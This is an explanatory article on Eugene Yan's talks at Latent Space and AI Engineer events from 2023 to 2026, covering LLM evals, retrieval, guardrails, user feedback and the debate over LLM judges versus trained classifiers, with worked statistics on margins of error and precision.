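# Eugene Yan on Latent Space and at AI Engineer events, 2023–2026

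## Eugene Yan, Latent Space and the AI Engineer conferences

Eugene Yan is a machine learning engineer from Singapore who has spent most of his career on recommendation systems, the software that selects and ranks the products, books or videos shown to each user. In 2026 he joined Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Since 2023 he has also spoken often about building products on large language models (LLMs), the models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. He gave many of these talks at the AI Engineer conferences and in online sessions run by Latent Space, a publication, podcast and community for people who build such products. His main subject was how to tell whether a system built on an LLM works.

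### From product rankings to source code

According to *Eugene Yan*, AI Engineer's profile of him, Yan studied psychology and business at Singapore Management University and first worked on trade agreements at Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry. He then taught himself technical skills and joined IBM, where he worked on fraud, workforce analytics and forecasts of job demand. A project on classifying products helped bring him to Lazada, an online retailer that Alibaba acquired. He became a vice president there and built systems that ranked products and sent push notifications. In *README*, a page on his site, Yan attributes his move into computing to curiosity about how people perceive, decide and behave.

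After Lazada, he led machine learning work on detecting disease and estimating the cost of care at uCare.ai, a healthcare startup. He then joined Amazon, where he built search and recommendation systems, and later LLM products that summarised, translated and answered questions. The programme entry for his 2023 talk, *Building Blocks for LLM Systems & Products*, lists him as a senior applied scientist; he was later promoted to principal. He is a member of technical staff at Anthropic, and his 2026 conference talk drew on several months of helping security teams use Claude to find and fix flaws in their code.

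Much of Yan's advice to LLM developers carried over habits from his years in recommendation, where teams have long had fixed measures of quality and a steady supply of clicks and purchases to learn from. In 2023 most developers of LLM products had neither.

### A newsletter, a podcast, a reading group and a conference

Shawn Wang, who goes by swyx, started Latent Space. According to TWIML's *Shawn (Swyx) Wang*, he had worked on developer tools at Amazon's cloud division, the investment firm Two Sigma and the startups Netlify, Temporal and Airbyte, and he founded Smol AI, the company behind the newsletter AI News. Latent Space's *By and for AI engineers* dates the newsletter to 2022 and the podcast to 2023, with Alessio Fanelli as founding cohost. On the Latent Space episode *The End of Finetuning*, Fanelli introduced himself as a partner at the venture capital firm Decibel Partners. swyx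 still leads the podcast, now with several other cohosts, and AI Engineer reports that the publication displayed more than 197,000 subscribers in August 2026.

The Paper Club is the community's weekly online session, in which a member presents one or more research papers and the others interrupt with questions. Latent Space now describes it as unrecorded, but when Yan presented at a July 2025 session titled *Evals for long-context Q&A (ft. Eugene Yan) + Ernie 4.5 Technical Report*, he told listeners not to bother with notes because there would be a recording.

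The conferences grew out of the newsletter. swyx announced the first one, the AI Engineer Summit, at the end of an essay he published there in June 2023. He organised it with Ben Dunphy, who had run the programming conference Reactathon. They planned for about 500 people, and the event took place in San Francisco on 9 and 10 October 2023. A larger event, the AI Engineer World's Fair, followed in 2024. On the eve of it, the podcast released an episode, Latent Space's *[High Agency] AI Engineer World's Fair Preview*, in which swyx looked back on the essay a year later. swyx edits the newsletter, hosts the podcast and helped found the conference, and all three address the same kind of developer.

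### What swyx meant by an AI engineer

That essay, Latent Space's *The Rise of the AI Engineer*, called this kind of developer an "AI engineer". swyx argued that software engineering would soon develop a new speciality in applying AI models, as it had earlier with "devops engineers" and "data engineers". These engineers would build products on foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that someone else has already trained. They would mostly use those models through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another and receive answers.

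The essay's diagram puts people who research and train models on one side of the API, and the AI engineer on the other, with the product and its users. swyx quoted the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who thought one could do well in the role "without ever training anything".

swyx's case rested largely on the short supply of researchers. He estimated that the world had about 5,000 LLM researchers and 50 million software engineers. Most companies could not hire the researchers, but they could use their models through an API. The order of work had also changed. Teams used to collect data and train a model before finding out whether anybody wanted the product, but now one engineer could write a prompt, try the idea on users and collect data afterwards. swyx counted ten times as many advertisements for machine learning engineers as for AI engineers on the jobs site Indeed, and predicted that the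 ratio would invert within five years.

Some of the essay's other numbers are less careful. swyx assumed that 100 to 1,000 times more people could build such prototypes, working 10 to 100 times faster, and concluded that they could test products 1,000 to 10,000 times more cheaply. Multiplying his ranges gives 1,000 to 100,000. More importantly, only the speed-up directly affects the cost of a single prototype. Having more people who can build one does not reduce that cost by the same factor.

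Yan is an odd fit for the definition. swyx guaranteed his readers that none of the successful AI engineers he had named knew PyTorch, a standard toolkit for training models, whereas Yan had trained models for years. The audience at the first Summit was closer to swyx's description. Wu (2023) reports in *AI Engineer Summit 2023* that he was one of the few data scientists there, among software engineers trying to move into the new field. Yan was therefore explaining the habits of machine learning to people who mostly came from outside it. People began to dispute openly in 2024 whether an AI engineer can do without those habits. AI Engineer's current account of the essay leaves more room for those habits, since it says practitioners may also fine-tune models (train them further on their own examples) and run models themselves.

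### The working vocabulary

Yan's talks rely on a few terms, including "eval," which means a repeatable test of how well an AI system does a given task. For example, if the system turns questions into database queries, the eval can run each query and check that it returns the expected result.

That works because there is an expected result. A conversation or a summary can be good in many ways, so developers often use an LLM judge, a language model prompted to grade another model's output. (Yan also uses the term "LLM-evaluator".) A judge might read a customer's question and a chatbot's reply and decide whether the reply answers the question. The judge can also be wrong, so people need to check its grades against their own.

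Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, deals with a different problem, which is that the facts a model needs may be missing from its training data. The system fetches relevant documents and adds them to the model's input before the model answers. A shop's AI assistant, for instance, can look up the current returns policy before telling a customer how long they have to return an item.

A guardrail is an automatic check on a model's output before it reaches the user. For example, it might hold back a summary because one sentence contradicts the source document. Yan said in 2023 that one can think of such factual checks as evals too. Evals test the system during development, whereas guardrails check each answer in live use.

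Precision and recall measure how well a system picks things out. Precision is the share of flagged items that are real, and recall is the share of real items that the system flags. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 chatbot replies are abusive, and that a filter flags 25 replies, of which 15 are abusive:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{15}{25} = 60\%, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{15}{20} = 75\%$$

A filter that flagged all 1,000 replies would reach 100% recall but only 2% precision, so the two numbers should be read together. This trade-off recurs in Yan's work, including his latest conference talk, AI Engineer's *Using LLMs to Secure Source Code* (2026). The talk describes one AI agent that searches code for possible flaws and aims for recall, and a separate agent that tries to confirm each flaw and aims for precision.

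### Where and when he spoke

*Speaking*, on Yan's site, lists one AI Engineer talk a year from 2023 to 2026, but his AI Engineer profile gives the total as five. He gave the 2023 talk on the Summit's first day, since he told the audience that two other speakers would cover retrieval "tomorrow".

| Date | Occasion | Subject | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2023 | AI Engineer Summit, San Francisco | Building blocks for LLM products | Yan alone |
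| June 2024 | Vanishing Gradients, a three-hour livestream | Lessons from a year of building with LLMs | Hugo Bowne-Anderson (host), Bryan Bischof, Charles Frye, Hamel Husain, Shreya Shankar |
| June 2024 | AI Engineer World's Fair, closing keynote | The same lessons, on stage | Bischof, Frye, Husain, Jason Liu, Shankar |
| 25 September 2024 | Latent Space Paper Club | Checking LLM judges against human graders | Shankar, who joined for the discussion |
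| March 2025 | Latent Space Paper Club | LLMs in recommendation and search | Paper Club members |
| 2025 | GTC, the chip maker NVIDIA's conference | Building applications with LLMs | Chip Huyen, who writes on machine learning engineering |
| June 2025 | AI Engineer World's Fair | LLMs in recommendation and search | Yan alone, as host of the track |
| July 2025 | Latent Space Paper Club | Testing answers about long documents (a Latent Space TV session followed in August) | Paper Club members |
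| 2026 | AI Engineer World's Fair | Using LLMs to find and fix security flaws | Yan alone |

The two entries for June 2024 concern the same long report, which Yan and five other practitioners wrote for the technical publisher O'Reilly about what they had learned from a year of work with LLMs. Bowne-Anderson discussed it with them on his livestream, and all six then presented it at the World's Fair. AI Engineer's *What We Learned From A Year of Building With LLMs* (2024) lists them with their employers at the time. Much of what Yan said that year therefore came from joint work, and other people made some of the best-known remarks at those events.

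There is no known episode of the main Latent Space podcast in which swyx and Fanelli interview Yan together. His own list of 32 talks includes several podcasts, among them Talk Python and Datacast, but no Latent Space interview. The list is weak evidence by itself because it also omits his Paper Club sessions and the livestream. The podcast feed is also long, and My Podcast Data's *Latent Space* counts 209 episodes. Still, every Latent Space recording that carries Yan's name and has a known format is a group session at which he presented research. The September 2024 session is easy to mistake for an interview because Summify's *Latent Space Podcast* lists its video among the ordinary episodes, distinguished only by the label "[Paper Club]". In a Paper Club session, Yan chose the material and did most of the talking, and nobody took him through his career or questioned him at length about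 his views, as a podcast host would.

### What the transcripts get wrong

The fullest record of several of these occasions is a transcript produced by Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition software, which handles ordinary sentences well but names and jargon poorly. The transcript of the 2023 talk renders the speaker's name as "Eugène Yen", "evals" as "e-vails" and "Anthropic" as "Entrophic". The transcript of the March 2025 session, *Improving RecSys and Search in the age of LLMs*, has "REXs" for "RecSys" (short for "recommendation systems") and "Swix" for "swyx".

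A reader can easily correct most of these errors, but wrong numbers are more likely to mislead. In another session, *Survey Paper Club*, the transcript has "GPT-40 and QAN 272B" where the speaker evidently meant GPT-4o and Qwen2 72B, so a model with 72 billion parameters appears to have 272 billion. A wrong percentage would be harder to notice because it would have no garbled name beside it.

The transcripts also don't label the speakers. In the middle of Yan's July 2025 presentation, somebody reports "a fun hallucination today", in which Google's Gemini invented timestamps "for our podcast". The story is almost certainly swyx's, perhaps read aloud by Yan from the chat, because it comes straight after the name "Sean" and the podcast is presumably Latent Space. Without the name, it would look like Yan's own experience. The presenter in *Survey Paper Club* calls himself only "Eugene". He is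 very probably Yan, since he mentions having read a dozen or more papers on testing answers about long documents, the subject Yan presented in July. The session is not in the table because his identity is an inference and the session has no firm date.

Some of the talks have better records. Yan published his slides and talking points for the first Summit as *AI Engineer 2023 Keynote*, which can be used to check the Whisper version. AI Engineer has turned the World's Fair talks into edited articles, and the 2026 article corrects some of the figures Yan gave on stage. The September 2024 session has the thinnest written record of those with a firm date. Latent Space Notes' *Validating The LLM Validators with Shreya* (2024) is a short summary with two quotations, only the first of which is attributed.

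## 2023: evals, retrieval, guardrails and feedback

Yan covered evals, retrieval-augmented generation, guardrails and user feedback in an 18-minute slot at the first AI Engineer Summit. His talk, *Building Blocks for LLM Systems & Products* (2023), condensed parts of a much longer article from that July, *Patterns for Building LLM-based Systems & Products*. He started with evals, which he called "the foundation of it all", and the problems with existing ones.

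### The trouble with general benchmarks

His main example was MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects. Developers widely used it to compare models, but there was no standard way to run it. Less than a week before the talk, Anthropic had reported that trivial formatting changes, such as different parentheses, altered a model's accuracy. On the same day, the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had asked whether such tests measure the model or the prompt.

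In the July article, Yan had described three ways of scoring the same MMLU question. The original MMLU code compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the letters A, B, C and D. HELM, a suite of benchmarks from Stanford, takes the model's most probable next token (a word or piece of a word), so a model that would begin its reply with "The" gets the question wrong, even if it gives the right letter a higher probability than the other three. The research group EleutherAI compares the probabilities of the complete answers, letter and text together. The choice of method can change a model's score and its rank among other models. According to the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, the standard since about 2024 for models that have finished training is to let them write an answer and then extract it, but the extraction step has formatting bugs of its own.

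All this is a good reason not to compare scores from different sources. The problem is smaller when a team runs two models through the same code, although the prompt may still suit one model better.

Yan also thought that some tests had become too easy. Developers usually tested summarisation by comparing a model's summary with a reference summary from the dataset. On two standard collections of news articles, CNN/Daily Mail and XSum, people rated the references below the models' summaries. ROUGE, a common score for this task, counts how many of the reference's words also occur in the model's summary, so a model can score lower for improving on a poor reference.

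Even a flawless benchmark may be irrelevant to what a developer is building. Yan said that MMLU might suit someone building a college-level chatbot, but few people in the room were doing that. Microsoft's *What AI benchmarks are not telling you* (2026) makes the same complaint, describing a developer who switches to the model at the top of a coding leaderboard and finds that it does no better on the company's own code.

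### Thirty to a hundred examples

Yan told his audience to write their own test by annotating 30 to 100 examples of the product's task, then to automate the grading. He cited Teknium, a developer of open models who had written 40 questions for one specialised task.

Forty questions can reveal only so much. If a system passes 80% of them, the 95% margin of error is roughly

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{40}} \approx \pm 12 \text{ percentage points}$$

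With 100 examples, the margin of error is still about 8 points. Comparing two versions on the same examples usually narrows it, since both tend to fail on the hard ones. A set of this size will catch a new prompt that breaks the product but will often miss one that makes it slightly worse. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends starting with 20 to 50 tasks because early changes tend to have large effects, and adds that mature products may need more.

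Yan wanted ordinary code to grade any output that has a right answer. For example, a team can run generated SQL, or compare the data a model extracted from a document with the expected fields and values. Open-ended output such as dialogue may need an LLM judge, which he warned was expensive.

Code can also grade answers wrongly. Yan (2023), in *Reflections on AI Engineer Summit 2023*, described a workshop exercise in which an agent had to find the cheapest book on an Amazon page. The agent failed because it answered "$6.78" and the expected answer was "6.78". Accepting any answer that contains the number would fix this, but somebody has to notice the problem first. In a more serious case, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% on a benchmark called CORE-Bench. A researcher then found several faults, including a grader that penalised "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…".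 After repairs to the test and a less restrictive setup for the agent, the score was 95%.

Yan was more pessimistic in that write-up than on stage. He concluded that there was "still no good way to do evals", and that there was little between brittle checks in code and costly grading by a model. But he agreed with Bryan Bischof, then head of AI at the data company Hex, who had told a panel that people who can't find a simple way to test responses are "probably not trying hard enough".

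### Twenty documents and one answer

On retrieval, Yan asked what a model does with the right documents once it has them. He relied on an experiment in *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023). The researchers took 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google and that annotators had answered from a Wikipedia paragraph. They gave the model each question with 20 Wikipedia passages of up to 100 tokens each. One passage contained the answer, and the other 19 were distractors, chosen because a search system ranked them as the most relevant passages without the answer. The researchers varied the position of the answer passage and counted an output as correct if it contained an accepted answer.

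The figures that Yan quoted match the results for OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo:

| What GPT-3.5-Turbo received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No passages (it answered from memory) | 56.1% |
| 20 passages, answer in the middle | below 56.1% at worst |
| 20 passages, answer first | about 75% |
| The answer passage alone | 88.3% |

Accuracy partly recovered when the answer came last. Samaya AI, where several of the researchers worked, reports in *Information overload* that accuracy fell by more than 20% when the answer moved from first to tenth place. So, as Yan said, the model did better without any documents than with the answer in the worst position.

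He was less exact about the 75%, which he gave as the accuracy to expect "even with perfect retrieval". A perfect retriever would return only the answer passage, and the model scored 88.3% when given that passage alone. So about half of the 25-point shortfall came from the 19 distractors, which better retrieval would have left out. His conclusion still holds, but the failure rate is nearly 12% rather than 25%, and some of those failures may have been correct answers in words that the grader didn't accept.

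Yan advised continuing to rank the best documents at the top, however large the context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) becomes. Other results in the paper, which he did not have time to mention, support this. A version of GPT-3.5-Turbo with four times the window performed almost identically to the standard version on inputs that fit in both. In a separate test with ordinary search results, going from 20 passages to 50 raised accuracy by only about 1.5 points for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 1 point for Anthropic's Claude-1.3. Position mattered less for Flan-UL2, a Google model with a different architecture. Its accuracy varied by only 1.9 points with the answer's position, as long as the input stayed within the length it had trained on. All of these models date from 2023 or earlier, and Yan returned to the subject of answer position in 2025.

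He also warned that models can't reliably tell when the documents are irrelevant, citing a single prompt as evidence. He gave GPT-4 a list of 20 science-fiction films that he supposedly liked, asked whether he would like *Twilight*, a vampire romance, and told it to reply "Not Applicable" if he wouldn't. GPT-4 noted the difference in genre and then suggested *E.T.*, because of its interspecies relationships. Yan attributed this to models being trained to be helpful, which makes it hard to get them to give no answer. He proposed a filter that uses embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together for similar items. If the embedding for *Twilight* is too far from those for the other films, the system stops before it asks the LLM. He said "I bet" this would work, but reported no test.

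### Checking a summary sentence by sentence

A model can misreport a document even when it has the right one. Yan's guardrail against this came from research on summarisation and uses natural language inference (NLI). An NLI model classifies a hypothesis as an entailment, a contradiction or neutral, given a premise. If the premise is that John likes all fruits, "John likes apples" is an entailment, "John dislikes apples" is a contradiction, and "John eats apples every day" is neutral because it could be true or false. To check a summary, a developer uses the document as the premise and the summary as the hypothesis.

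The check works better on smaller pieces of text. Suppose a document reads, "The museum opened in 1974. It closed in March for repairs and will reopen in June," and a model summarises it as, "The museum opened in 1974. It will reopen in May." Checking the whole summary at once gives a single verdict, although only the first sentence is correct. When the sentences are checked separately, the first is an entailment and the second a contradiction, so the product can remove or regenerate the second. In the example on Yan's slide, the NLI model passed a whole summary although its last sentence was wrong. In the research Yan cited, detection improved when documents were split into paragraphs, and improved again when they were split into sentences.

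Splitting text into sentences can remove context. "It closed in March" means little without the sentence before it, and a claim that draws on two sentences can look unsupported. Developers must also decide how to treat neutral results. In the July article, Yan suggested that neutral can stand for uncertainty. That is lenient for a summary, because if the document neither supports nor contradicts a sentence, the model has added it.

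Another of Yan's methods is to generate the same summary several times and measure how similar the versions are, either by the word sequences they share or by their embeddings. It comes from SelfCheckGPT, which is based on the assumption that facts from the document will recur while invented details will vary. The check can miss a mistake that the model makes every time, and it can flag accurate summaries that select different details. Generating several summaries also multiplies the cost of each answer. Yan's remaining option was to have a strong LLM score the summary, but he said, without giving figures, that he had seen simpler methods do better on factual consistency at far lower cost.

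Few of the people Yan spoke to at the Summit worried about guardrails. He thought this was because most of them were building for tasks such as marketing copy and code, which rely less on factual consistency, but he acknowledged that their lack of concern might be a blind spot.

### What a click reveals

Yan wanted user feedback partly as material for evals and fine-tuning, since a team can keep both when it replaces its model. Few users give feedback when asked. When Yan asked who clicked ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, about a dozen of 500 people raised their hands, according to his slide notes.

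Products can also collect implicit feedback from ordinary use. Between 30 and 50 people said they clicked ChatGPT's "copy code" button. Yan then showed a snippet that passed an `nrows` argument to `pandas.read_parquet`, a Python data-loading function that has no such argument. A user who copied the code would discover the error only after running it. The click shows only that someone meant to try the code, so a team that counted every copied snippet as a success would put broken code into its training data.

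Midjourney, an image generator, has more informative buttons. It produces four images for each prompt, and the user can rerun the prompt, vary one of the images or upscale one to a larger size. Yan interpreted a rerun as negative feedback, a variation as a small positive and an upscale as a large positive. Users can tell whether they like an image by looking at it. Varying or upscaling one image also indicates that they prefer it to the other three. A rerun is harder to interpret because the user may like all four images and want more.

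His other example, the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, is less convincing. Programmers accept or reject its suggestions dozens of times a day, and Yan called the result a golden dataset. But they usually accept a suggestion before running it, just as they do when copying code from ChatGPT, so what they do with the code afterwards is better evidence. In the July article, Yan counted keeping a suggestion whole as stronger positive feedback than accepting it and then editing it. He was modest about the whole subject, telling the audience, "I don't have any good answers."

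### Does looking by hand scale?

Five minutes into the talk, Yan told developers not to discount "eyeballing", or reading a model's outputs, even if they had automated evals. At the end he said that it "doesn't scale" and was good "as a final vibe check".

Reading every output by hand doesn't scale for the work Yan had in mind. He said he ran tens of experiments a day. Thirty experiments on 40 examples each would produce 1,200 outputs, which would take ten hours to read at half a minute each. After the Summit, however, he reported that some teams read a sample of a few dozen queries every week, which let them quickly notice when a new model made the product worse. At half a minute per query, that takes less than half an hour a week, however many experiments the team runs.

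However, Yan's own evidence supports a larger role for reading outputs than a "final vibe check." He had cited Jonathan Frankle of MosaicML, a company that trained language models, who told the Latent Space podcast that he didn't believe any of the metrics captured what his team cared about. The team asked its model for games for a 3-year-old and a 7-year-old and watched how the answer changed throughout training. Frankle found this more valuable than the scores. People also have to read outputs at the start to annotate 30 examples. The two pieces of advice fit together if automated evals handle the repeated comparisons in between. Anthropic similarly lists "doesn't scale" among the drawbacks of reading transcripts by hand, yet tells teams to read a sample every week.

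### Evals against "vibes"

Other developers asked whether they needed formal evals at all. Their best argument was that some products had succeeded without them. The podcaster Aakash Gupta (Aakash, in *Evals are the new PRD*) said he had interviewed product leaders whose AI features helped their companies reach valuations of $500 million to $1 billion "just on vibes".

In December 2025 Latent Space released a 35-minute debate between Ankur Goyal, founder of the evals company Braintrust, and Malte Ubl, chief technology officer of the web development company Vercel. It was mainly about whether the makers of coding agents really use evals or mostly trust their intuition. Summify's *The Great Evals Debate* (2025), a summary of the video, does not attribute the arguments to either man. Rigorous evals take a lot of resources and intuition takes almost none, so a team has to consider what each kind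 of feedback is worth to it. One argument was that companies such as Anthropic are a poor guide for everyone else because their product developers work beside the people who train the model and write its evals, while outside developers have to use the model as it is.

Anthropic's account of its coding agent, Claude Code, gives some support to both sides of the debate. The team started with quick changes based on feedback from employees and outside users. It added evals later, first for narrow matters such as concision and file edits, then for harder ones such as over-engineering. Informal judgement probably worked early on because the developers were building for people like themselves and could recognise bad code. Engineers building for doctors or accountants can't judge outputs so easily. According to Summify, the debate also covered how product managers in fields such as finance and healthcare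 can use evals to specify what a good answer looks like.

Goyal's position is milder than the word "debate" suggests. He told Gupta that vibe checks are a form of eval, for people who are still doing things that don't scale. He argues for more formal evals partly because of speed. In *Five Hard-Earned Lessons About Evals*, Goyal (2025) proposed that good evals should let a team put a new model into its product within 24 hours. Anthropic agrees that evals speed up such changes and writes that teams without them face weeks of testing. But Goyal sells eval software, and Anthropic gives no data for its estimate.

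In 2023, Yan had told developers to begin with a fixed set of annotated examples. The debate also updated that advice. By Summify's account, the best teams now find failures in the records of live use, reproduce them offline and test each fix alongside other cases. Hamel Husain, who worked with Yan on the 2024 O'Reilly report, also starts from failures. In *The Revenge of the Data Scientist*, Husain (2026) criticised teams for adopting generic scores for helpfulness or coherence before looking at their data to see what was breaking.

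Yan returned to faulty benchmarks in a 2026 article, *Lessons from 12 Evals: Where They Break and What to Measure Instead*. On his site, he says it covers how people build benchmarks, what bugs the benchmarks have and what he thinks should change. The subtitle matches his 2023 response to the flaws in MMLU, which was to propose a different test.

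## 2024: the dispute over LLM judges and the AI engineer's skills

At the AI Engineer World's Fair in June 2024, Yan gave the closing keynote with his five co-authors on the O'Reilly report. The report began as complaints in a group chat and, by the podcast Vanishing Gradients' count, contains 42 lessons. His co-authors thanked him for doing most of the work of combining their drafts and for contributing a large share of the lessons. On stage, Bischof covered strategy with Charles Frye of the cloud company Modal. Husain and the consultant Jason Liu covered teams and hiring, and Yan covered techniques with Shreya Shankar, then a doctoral student at UC Berkeley.

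Yan began with evals again, this time advising teams to break the task into parts. For example, a team can grade a summary separately for factual consistency, relevance and information density. Ordinary code can't do much of that grading, and Yan and Shankar disagreed about what should do it instead.

### A prompt or a trained classifier

"I don't know how I feel about LLM-as-a-judge," Yan said. Shankar replied that she was "super bullish" on it. A developer can build a judge by writing a prompt that describes the criterion and gives a few examples of good and bad outputs. The alternative is to train a small classifier, which assigns a label such as "consistent" or "inconsistent", or a small reward model, which gives a score. Both require labelled data and a training pipeline before the team can grade anything.

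Yan answered that judges are hard to align with the criteria of a particular business. With a few hundred to a few thousand examples, he said, a team could easily fine-tune a simple model that would be more precise. He also thought judges were slow. To be fairly precise, a judge has to write out its reasoning before its verdict (a technique called chain of thought), which he estimated would take five to eight seconds, against about ten milliseconds for a classifier. He called this a difference of two orders of magnitude, but his figures give

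$$\frac{5\ \text{s}}{0.01\ \text{s}} = 500 \quad \text{to} \quad \frac{8\ \text{s}}{0.01\ \text{s}} = 800,$$

which is closer to three. AI Engineer's written version of the talk notes that he specified no model, hardware or load, so the ratio is only a rough guide.

The delay is a problem when a user is waiting for the answer, but Yan, Bischof and colleagues (2024) wrote in *What We Learned from a Year of Building with LLMs (Part I)* that the extra seconds are no problem when the grading runs in batches. A team grading 1,000 test outputs, for example, can send 50 requests at a time and finish in a couple of minutes.

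The same article supports Yan on accuracy, stating that classifiers and reward models can be more accurate than LLM judges at lower cost. The best evidence is in the sequel, *What We Learned from a Year of Building with LLMs (Part II)* (Yan, Bischof and colleagues, 2024), which cites DistilBART, a model with 400 million parameters, tiny by LLM standards. After fine-tuning on public data, it detected hallucinations with an ROC-AUC of 0.84, meaning that it would correctly rank a random pair of faithful and unfaithful texts 84% of the time. It did better than most LLMs at less than 5% of their latency and cost. That makes it at least 20 times faster, a smaller advantage than the one Yan gave on stage.

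The articles are also more favourable to LLM judges than Yan was. They recommend asking a judge to choose between two outputs, then repeating the comparison with the order swapped, because judges can favour an output for its position. A judge used this way usually picks the better option, though its measure of how much better is unreliable. In one case, a team reviewed its judge's critiques with stakeholders and raised the judge's agreement with people from 68% to 94% in three rounds. High agreement can be misleading, however, because if people pass 90% of outputs, a judge that passes everything will agree with them 90% of the time.

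Yan's case depends most on how hard it is to get labels. At half a minute each, 3,000 labels take 25 hours. Labeling takes even longer when defects are rare. Yan and colleagues put the usual rate of factual inconsistency at 5–10%, so 1,000 random summaries would include only 50 to 100 bad ones to learn from. Public or synthetic data can reduce the work, as it did for DistilBART. An LLM judge also needs labels, but only enough to check its grades.

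Shankar conceded to the other side that an LLM judge is "toast" if nobody keeps its prompt and examples in line with the team's current idea of a good output. She thought trained models suffered less from this, but she gave no evidence. Trained models could easily suffer more, since editing a prompt takes minutes and retraining requires fresh labels.

She concluded that teams should start with a judge and improve its alignment over time if they are prototyping, have few outputs to grade and can't spare much effort. She said teams with more resources, or a product they know will last, should fine-tune a model. Yan did not dispute this.

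### Using one check for testing and live use

Shankar wanted developers to keep reading outputs after launch. She described a startup that sent every output of a new agent to a Slack channel in real time, then switched to daily batches after a couple of weeks. She advised looking for failures with something in common, such as a topic or a data source, because developers can't work out what to fix from outputs labelled only "bad".

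People can't read every output, so Yan proposed guardrails for the rest. He considered some of them basic, including checks for toxicity, personal information and the wrong language. The language check matters because a model asked to summarise a foreign-language advertisement on an English website will sometimes reply in the advertisement's language.

His tip was to build reference-free evals, because they can also serve as guardrails. Suppose a team is developing a news summariser. A reference-based eval compares each summary with an ideal one, so it works only for articles that somebody has already summarised well. A reference-free eval compares the summary with the article itself, for example with the entailment check that Yan had described in 2023. During development, the team can run this check on 100 articles to see whether a new prompt leads to fewer contradictions. In live use, the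 team can run it on the summary of an article published a minute ago and withhold the summary if it fails. The team still needs labelled examples to train and test the check, but not an ideal summary for every new article.

Yan and colleagues wrote that such evals and guardrails "can be used interchangeably". This goes too far, because the two uses tolerate different errors. If 5% of 10,000 summaries are unfaithful, a guardrail that catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the others would stop 400 bad summaries and withhold 475 good ones. The same check might still show which of two prompts is better, since it would make similar mistakes on both. A guardrail therefore often needs stronger evidence before it flags anything. It also has to be fast, so Yan's complaint about slow judges applies most strongly to guardrails. By September he was presenting the two uses as a choice. In *Weights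 & Biases LLM-Evaluator Hackathon*, he describes opening that event with a talk that included a decision tree for, among other things, "evaluator vs. guardrail".

A summary can also pass a consistency check by being vague. The joint article warns that too much emphasis on factual consistency may make summaries less specific and less relevant, so a team that uses this check also needs one for relevance.

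### What the AI engineer lacked

Fine-tuning a classifier takes skills that many AI engineers lacked. Husain and Liu had just spent nine minutes of the keynote on what the role was missing.

Husain said he loved the term "AI engineer" and thanked swyx for popularising it, but he objected to the diagram in swyx's essay, which lists chains, agents, tooling and infrastructure on the AI engineer's side of the API, but not evals or data. Husain thought many people had taken this literally and concluded they didn't need to learn about evals. They could build a first version faster than ever with the new tools and some informal checks, but then stalled because they couldn't measure whether a change had helped.

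He also thought the title encouraged companies to expect too much. When anything goes wrong with the AI, a company turns to its AI engineer, who may not have the skills to fix it. "Data scientist" had once been a similar catch-all, until companies split the work among more specific jobs. Husain was blunter outside the keynote. In a post that Bowne-Anderson reproduces, also from June 2024, he called the title "harmful" in most cases he had encountered.

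Husain proposed training engineers. He said he and Liu had found that four to six weeks of deliberate practice could make them really good at evals and at working with data. This was an impression from consulting for about 20 companies, and he did not say how they measured the improvement. He also had a commercial interest in the idea, at least later, when he and Shankar taught a paid course on evals.

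Liu made his points by giving mock advice on how to ruin a business. He told companies to keep buying tools and to try a different database if a retrieval system doesn't work. He suggested cutting a $2,000 monthly OpenAI bill by hiring a machine learning engineer for $250,000 a year and 1% of the company, though the salary alone would be more than ten times the annual bill. He also recommended a vague job title, such as "ninja", "wizard" or "AI engineer".

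Yan said nothing about the title or about hiring in his part of the keynote. The closest source for his view is the second O'Reilly article, which all six signed. Yan and colleagues accepted that the AI engineer was a new role but warned against the belief that "AI engineering is all you need". They wrote that a team of only AI engineers would probably lack the skills for effective evaluation. They recommended building the product first, with or without an AI engineer, then bringing in platform or data engineers to collect data, and only then hiring a machine learning engineer to improve the system. The team should have an expert in the product's subject throughout. They based the warning on consulting for more than a dozen companies, which sounds more like Husain's and Liu's experience than Yan's, since he worked at Amazon.

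This order of hiring leaves the design of metrics and evaluation systems to the last stage, which is in tension with Yan's other advice. When Shankar asked him on the Vanishing Gradients livestream for his top lessons, the first was to run evals throughout development. (The others were to use BM25, an established formula for keyword search, and to build systems that outlast any one model.) To address this, the article recommends consulting a machine learning engineer regularly from the start without hiring one full-time. The order also favours Shankar's side of the argument about judges, since a young company that follows it will have nobody to train a classifier.

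### How EvalGen checks a judge

Three months later, on 25 September, Yan presented Shankar's research on judges to the Latent Space Paper Club. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, had built a tool called EvalGen, which chooses automated checks by comparing them with a person's grades. It works in four steps:

1. GPT-4 reads the developer's prompt and suggests criteria in plain language, such as "contains no personal information". The developer edits the list and decides whether code or an LLM judge should check each one.
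2. GPT-4 writes several versions of each check, and EvalGen runs them on the outputs.
3. While this is happening, the developer grades some outputs as good or bad.
4. For each criterion, EvalGen selects the version that best matches the developer's grades and reports how well the whole set of checks does.

The report uses two measures:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{bad outputs that fail at least one check}}{\text{all bad outputs}}$$

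$$\text{false failure rate} = \frac{\text{good outputs that fail at least one check}}{\text{all good outputs}}$$

Coverage is recall for bad outputs. Summify's summary of the session incorrectly describes the false failure rate as a lack of precision.

The researchers compared EvalGen with SPADE, an earlier system that generates criteria and checks without asking anyone. The two tasks were extracting facts from doctor-patient conversations and writing product descriptions for an online shop.

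| | Medical, EvalGen | Medical, SPADE | Product, EvalGen | Product, SPADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad outputs | 27 of 84 | 27 of 84 | 49 of 100 | 49 of 100 |
| Number of checks | 3 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Coverage | 33% | 33% | 73% | 49% |
| False failure rate | 10% | 10% | 39% | 39% |

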